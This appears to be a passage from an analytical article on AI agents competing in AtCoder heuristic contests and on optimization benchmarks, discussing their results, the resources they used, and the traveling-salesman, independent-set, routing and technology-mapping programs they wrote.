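Imajuku and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized solutions to ALE-Bench's problems. The models did no better on contests held before their training data ended than on later ones, and an organizer who inspected the 12 best programs from the refinement experiment found no copying. Models cannot have memorized solutions to live contests, because the problems are new.

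| Contest | Agent | Place | Human contestants | Computing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046, spring 2025 | ALE-Agent, early version | 154th | Not given | Two parallel searches, 50 revisions per step |
| AHC047, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st | Over 1,000 | Not given |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 12 | Not given |
| AHC058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st | 804 | About $1,300 |
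| World Tour Finals, July 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 12 | Not given |

The early version of ALE-Agent entered AHC046 using the wide search without the expert advice, and had a performance of 1,915. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that a month later the agent finished 21st in AHC047.

The World Tour Finals bring the strongest contestants to Tokyo. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists the heuristic final as a ten-hour contest on 16 July. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won with about 9.5% more points than OpenAI's model, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help for the full ten hours and that OpenAI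 did not say which model it was.

ALE-Agent won for the first time on 14 December 2025, in AHC058, a four-hour contest about planning the production of machines that build other machines. Sakana AI reports that the agent worked autonomously, made its first submission after two hours and immediately took the lead. It called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times, an average of about 20 calls per minute. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. The agent's solution surprised him, but he thought people had still constructed better initial plans. He attributed the agent's success to more trial and error than any person could do, combined with the models' reasoning.

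This was one win in a series of contests. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), a Russian press report, gives the agent's earlier places as 8th to 53rd, which omits its 154th place in AHC046. Sakana AI calculates that the agent's results through AHC058 correspond to a rating of 2,592, or 66th among active contestants. For comparison, AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* lists a rating of 3,281 for eijirou, who qualified for the 2026 final.

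That final lasted two days, and OpenAI's system won. According to the Korean journalist 안 in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁*, contestants had to place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the layout. The system scored close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score, although a human contestant briefly led on the second day.

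A sevenfold score depends on the scoring formula, so it does not mean that the solution was seven times better. Psyho's estimate, reported in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), is easier to interpret. He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system, but said this was hard to predict. OpenAI sponsored both finals, but the same article reports that the organizers had chosen a problem meant to favour people, which makes it less likely that the 2026 problem happened to suit OpenAI's system.

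### Equal deadlines, unequal resources

The live results are strong evidence that agents can now write excellent programs for new optimization problems within hours. The opponents were experts. In the finals, the last ranking used inputs that were not used in the provisional ranking, so an agent could not have won by fitting its program to known test data.

There were few events, however, and each had only one problem. On ALE-Bench's ten problems, the full ALE-Agent's performance ranged from 1,189 to 2,880, so a single contest is weak evidence of an agent's usual level. ALE-Agent's win also stands out partly because it was the best result in a series. OpenAI's two finals show progress more clearly, since OpenAI moved from second place to first against similar opposition, but the problems and models differed.

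A person can write and test perhaps a few dozen programs in four hours, while ALE-Agent made almost 4,800 model calls, so the result doesn't show how the agent would have done with as few attempts.

The contrast may have been even greater in the 2026 final. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* states that nobody could submit between 22:00 and 08:00. It is unclear whether OpenAI's system kept working while the finalists slept. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small program around it to increase the computing effort. He did not say how much computing it used.

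An agent that gets no help during a contest can still depend on human expertise. People wrote ALE-Agent's advice on simulated annealing and designed its search. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls OpenAI's 2025 entry a specially adapted model, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI says it did not train its systems for particular competitions. Some entries also openly combine human and machine work. The human team that won the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, which included the Sakana AI researcher Akiba, wrote code that Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve system then improved.

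Finally, people write even the best contest entries in hours or, at most, two weeks. Imajuku and colleagues note that contestants often beat the winning score when they keep working after a contest ends. LKH-3 and the other specialized solvers in FrontierCO are each the result of years of such work on a single problem. An agent that beats every contestant on a new routing problem may therefore still lose to LKH-3 on the traveling salesman problem. Researchers could test this by running a contest-winning agent on FrontierCO's instances, with the same hour per instance as the specialized solvers.

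## What kinds of algorithms the agents write

In the best-documented cases, the agents built their programs from known operations research methods. They improved these programs mainly by speeding up the code, combining methods and adjusting settings. But the papers discuss few programs in detail. Sun and colleagues trace one run in their main text and leave further examples to an appendix, Feng and colleagues describe two of the 24 final programs their three agents wrote, and *HeuriGym* prints the code from one run on one problem. These runs used o3-mini and o4-mini, OpenAI models from the first half of 2025.

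### A program for the traveling salesman problem

In CO-Bench's traveling-salesman run, greedy refinement first sped up the code with array operations and a k-d tree. Array operations pass many calculations at once to compiled library code. The k-d tree repeatedly divides the map in two, so the program can find nearby cities without measuring every distance. With 1,000 cities there are 499,500 pairs, but at most 10,000 links remain if the program considers only each city's ten nearest neighbours. The faster code can try more changes to the tour within its ten-second limit.

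The agent later added perturbation, which randomly alters part of the tour when no small change shortens it, and then the program starts improving the tour again. The last versions used simulated annealing and adapted their methods to the number of cities. Adapting to size makes sense when every instance has the same time limit, because a number of trials that suits 100 cities may take far too long with 10,000.

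Sun and colleagues conclude that language models are good at applying established techniques but fail to devise new algorithms. The run clearly supports the first claim, since every step in it is a textbook technique. It is weak evidence for the second, because the traveling salesman problem is among the most thoroughly studied in the field and there is probably little left to discover in 64 attempts.

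### A program for independent set

Self-Refine's program for independent set narrowly beat the specialized solver KaMIS on FrontierCO's easy graphs. The program first shrinks the graph by settling the easy decisions, a step called kernelization. When a node has only one neighbour, the simplest rule puts the node in the set and deletes the neighbour. This is safe because swapping the neighbour for the node never makes a solution smaller. On five nodes linked in a chain, the rule selects the first, third and fifth and solves the problem without search.

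If the remaining graph is small, the program solves it exactly with a branch-and-bound method in the style of Etsuji Tomita. Tomita's algorithms find the largest clique, so the program can apply them to the complement of the graph. They colour the candidate nodes so that linked nodes never share a colour. Since all the nodes in a clique need different colours, the number of colours limits how many candidates can join the clique. If five colours are enough for the candidates, a clique of 10 nodes can grow to at most 15, and the search can drop it if it has already found a clique of 15.

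For larger graphs, the program uses a local search in the style of Andrade, Resende and Werneck, which removes one node from the set and tries to insert two others. It also keeps a pool of good solutions and creates new ones from them through crossover and path relinking. Crossover combines parts of two solutions. Path relinking changes one solution into another step by step and checks whether any intermediate solution is better than both.

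KaMIS also combines graph reduction with evolutionary search, and Werneck is one of its authors. The agent therefore seems to have beaten KaMIS with a method much like its own.

Some parts of the program probably contributed little to that result. For example, nodes in the complement of C4000.5 have about 2,000 neighbours on average, so rules for nodes with very few neighbours have nothing to remove.

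### A program for vehicle routing

FunSearch's program for vehicle routing, which finished just ahead of the classical solver HGS on the hard instances, is an iterated local search. Like the tour program above, it improves a solution until it gets stuck, then disturbs the solution and improves it again. It uses regret insertion to help place customers and variable neighbourhood descent to help choose which changes to try.

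Regret insertion chooses which customer to add to the routes next by comparing each customer's best option with the second best and placing the customer with the largest difference first. Suppose customers E and F both fit best into the same van, which has room for only one of them. E would add 4 blocks to that van's route and 5 to another's, while F would add 6 and 15. A program that always makes the insertion that adds the least distance places E first and then has to put F in the other van, for a total of 19 blocks. Regret insertion places F first, because missing the best van adds 9 blocks for F and only 1 for E, and the total is 11.

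Variable neighbourhood descent works through a list of kinds of change, such as moving one customer or swapping two. The program moves on to the next kind when the current one no longer improves the solution, and returns to the start of the list after an improvement. It counts a solution as stuck only when no kind of change on the list improves it.

### Technology mapping, round by round

HeuriGym's technology-mapping run allows a closer look, because the code from all five rounds is public. To use as few lookup tables as possible, the program considers, for every gate n, sets of up to six signals, called cuts, that could feed a table producing n's output. OpenAI's o4-mini-high estimated the number of tables needed for each gate with the formula

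cost(n) = 1 + min over all cuts C of Σ cost(m), summed over the signals m in C,

where the circuit's own inputs cost nothing. Suppose gate a has six circuit inputs, gate b has two others, and gate n combines a and b. With the cut {a, b}, n needs three tables: one each for a, b and n. If b's two inputs go directly into n's table alongside a, two tables are enough. A single table for everything would need eight inputs, which is too many.

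The program uses dynamic programming, reusing each gate's cost for the gates that follow. The rounds differ mainly in how they limit the number of cuts.

| Round | How the program chose cuts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Considered all cuts of up to six signals, dropping only those that contained a smaller cut |
| 2 | Made no choice and copied the circuit, with one table per gate |
| 3 | Kept at most 20 cuts per gate, preferring those with few signals |
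| 4 | Kept at most 30, preferring those with a low estimated cost |
| 5 | Kept up to 64 in circuits of up to 1,500 nodes, and fewer in larger ones |

In response to the timeouts in round 1, the model wrote a naive program in round 2 that finished every instance but used many unnecessary tables. In later rounds, it looked for a compromise between the first two programs, limiting cuts in a way that resembles the pruning in ABC, the expert program for this problem. As in the traveling-salesman run, the model ended up with settings that depend on instance size.

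The code in rounds 4 and 5 also contains a mistake that is not visible in the scores. In rounds 1 and 3, each gate's list of cuts includes the gate's own output, which allows a later table to use that output as an input while absorbing a neighbouring gate. The programs of rounds 4 and 5 leave this entry out and, judging by the code, would use three tables in the example above, where two are enough. *HeuriGym* describes round 4 as a broader exploration of solutions, which is true of the limit on cuts, but the missing entry rules out some covers. The fifth program still had the highest QYI of the run, so its other changes evidently outweighed the mistake. The model received only a total cost for each instance as feedback, and it could not tell from this that a program never considers certain covers.

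All four dynamic programs also count a table twice if two gates share it, so they can misjudge which cut needs the fewest tables. Established mapping tools usually correct for sharing, which may explain part of the remaining gap to ABC.

### Calls to existing solvers

An agent's program can also use existing software for part of the work. In CO-Bench, the programs from greedy refinement did so more often as its runs went on. By step 64, its programs for nine of the 36 problems (25%) used an existing solver, always OR-Tools, PuLP or SciPy. PuLP passes linear formulas to a separate solver, and SciPy is a scientific library with some optimization functions. No program called a specialized solver such as LKH.

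The increase is unsurprising because greedy refinement keeps a new program only if its development score rises. It therefore tends to keep calls to an existing solver when that solver suits the problem. For example, SciPy has a fast exact method for the assignment problem, and greedy refinement had a perfect score on that problem.

The 25% figure for solver use may be slightly too high. Sun and colleagues give importing a solver library as their example of solver use, but SciPy provides k-d trees as well as solvers. If they counted every program that imports SciPy, they included programs that used only its k-d trees, to find nearby cities.

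Sun and colleagues infer that the agent lacks the knowledge to choose the best solver for each problem. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent avoids LKH because the program may not be installed. Python users can install OR-Tools, PuLP and SciPy with one command each, but they have to compile LKH, which is a separate C program. Researchers could test this explanation by installing LKH, telling the agent that it is available and rerunning the search.

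For most problems, the agents wrote the whole search themselves instead of calling a solver. Feng and colleagues also observe that FrontierCO's results did not depend critically on existing solvers. Calling a solver is not necessarily a worse design, however, since GB21-MH, FrontierCO's classical solver for p-median problems, also relies partly on exact optimization.

### Whether models can tell which method will work

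o4-mini's programs used many good methods, but its results varied enormously from problem to problem. Feng and colleagues point out that the agents matched HGS on large vehicle-routing instances but did badly on large tours, although both are routing problems. They suggest that models learn many heuristics in training and can combine them in new ways, but cannot reliably predict how well the combinations will work. Each run may therefore produce a different strategy, whose quality depends largely on chance.

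The detailed results include two cases where one of two agents did better on the easy set but much worse on the hard set, as measured by average primal gap.

| Problem | Agent | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | Self-Refine | 3.9% | 27.5% |
| Vehicle routing | FunSearch | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Flexible job shop | FunSearch | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Flexible job shop | Self-Refine | 6.7% | 1.1% |

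Judgement matters most where the agents get no feedback. In vehicle routing, they tested their programs on instances with 20 to 500 customers. Self-Refine's program did well on the easy instances, which are in that range. The hard instances have 3,000 to 30,000 customers, and the model could not have told from the development scores that its program would do so poorly on them.

This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, because the model may have lacked information rather than judgement. FrontierCO's published example prompt, which is for the traveling salesman problem, describes the task and the input format but not how large the test instances are. If the vehicle-routing prompt was similar, even an expert would not have known to prepare for 30,000 customers.

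The programs written for the p-median problem are better evidence of poor judgement. Feng and colleagues report that they frequently ran out of memory during the search, even though the instances had only 500 sites. A table of all distances between 500 sites has 250,000 entries, which fits easily into memory, so the programs must have wasted memory in some other way. A competent programmer would probably have noticed the waste before running them.

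The hypothesis could be tested directly by showing a model ten finished programs, telling it the size of the test instances, and asking it to predict how the programs will rank before anyone runs them. If its ranking were no better than chance, the hypothesis would be much more convincing. If it ranked them well, the better remedy would be to put the instance sizes in the prompt.

### What would count as a new algorithm

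Feng and colleagues say that current models fall short of novel algorithmic reasoning, meaning "algorithms that cannot be mapped to existing ones". In their 2026 conference slides, they add that agents "rarely discover new algorithms" and that the gains come largely from configuring and orchestrating known ones better.

Besides the two programs described above, their published evidence is a word cloud, in which more frequent words appear larger. Simulated annealing and large neighbourhood search stand out across many problems. The cloud shows which methods are popular, but it is a poor test of novelty because a new method has no established name to appear under. A program labelled "large neighbourhood search" might also contain a new rule for choosing which customers to remove.

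For their case studies, Feng and colleagues chose only two of the three programs that had beaten a classical solver in their main comparison, leaving out ReEvo's program for independent set. They also relied on their own reading to decide that a program contained nothing new, and they describe no procedure for comparing programs with the literature and no independent reviewers. Their judgement is still plausible, since every component they name is familiar and they know the field well.

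Most human work would also fail a definition of novelty that excludes combining or extending known methods. LKH-3 extends an earlier solver that builds on the Lin–Kernighan method of the 1970s. HGS combines a genetic algorithm with local search. *HeuriGym* notes that the leading teams in a 2025 contest on intra-operator parallelism also mostly used metaheuristics, and differed in how they prepared the data and optimized the search. Its survey of pickup and delivery lists simulated annealing, large neighbourhood search and iterated local search among the prominent methods of the past three decades. Much of what human specialists do is combine and tune known methods, so an agent that does this well is useful even if it never invents one.

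But this argument does not make the agents equal to the specialists. LKH-3 builds on the work of people who found unusually effective ways to change a tour, which later programmers could reuse. None of the agent programs that the three papers discuss in detail contains a component that others would obviously want to adopt. One can therefore ask, more modestly, whether a program contains a rule that specialists cannot find in the literature and performs worse without it, rather than whether the whole program is new.

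Researchers can test whether a rule affects a program's results by removing the rule and running the program again. Feng and colleagues ran this kind of test on two neural solvers. On the easy traveling-salesman instances, the neural network DIFUSCO with a simple local search had a gap of 4.2%, and the local search alone had a gap of 20.1%. They published no such test for the agents' programs. One such test would replace regret insertion with cheapest insertion in FunSearch's routing program to see whether that choice mattered for the program's narrow win over HGS.
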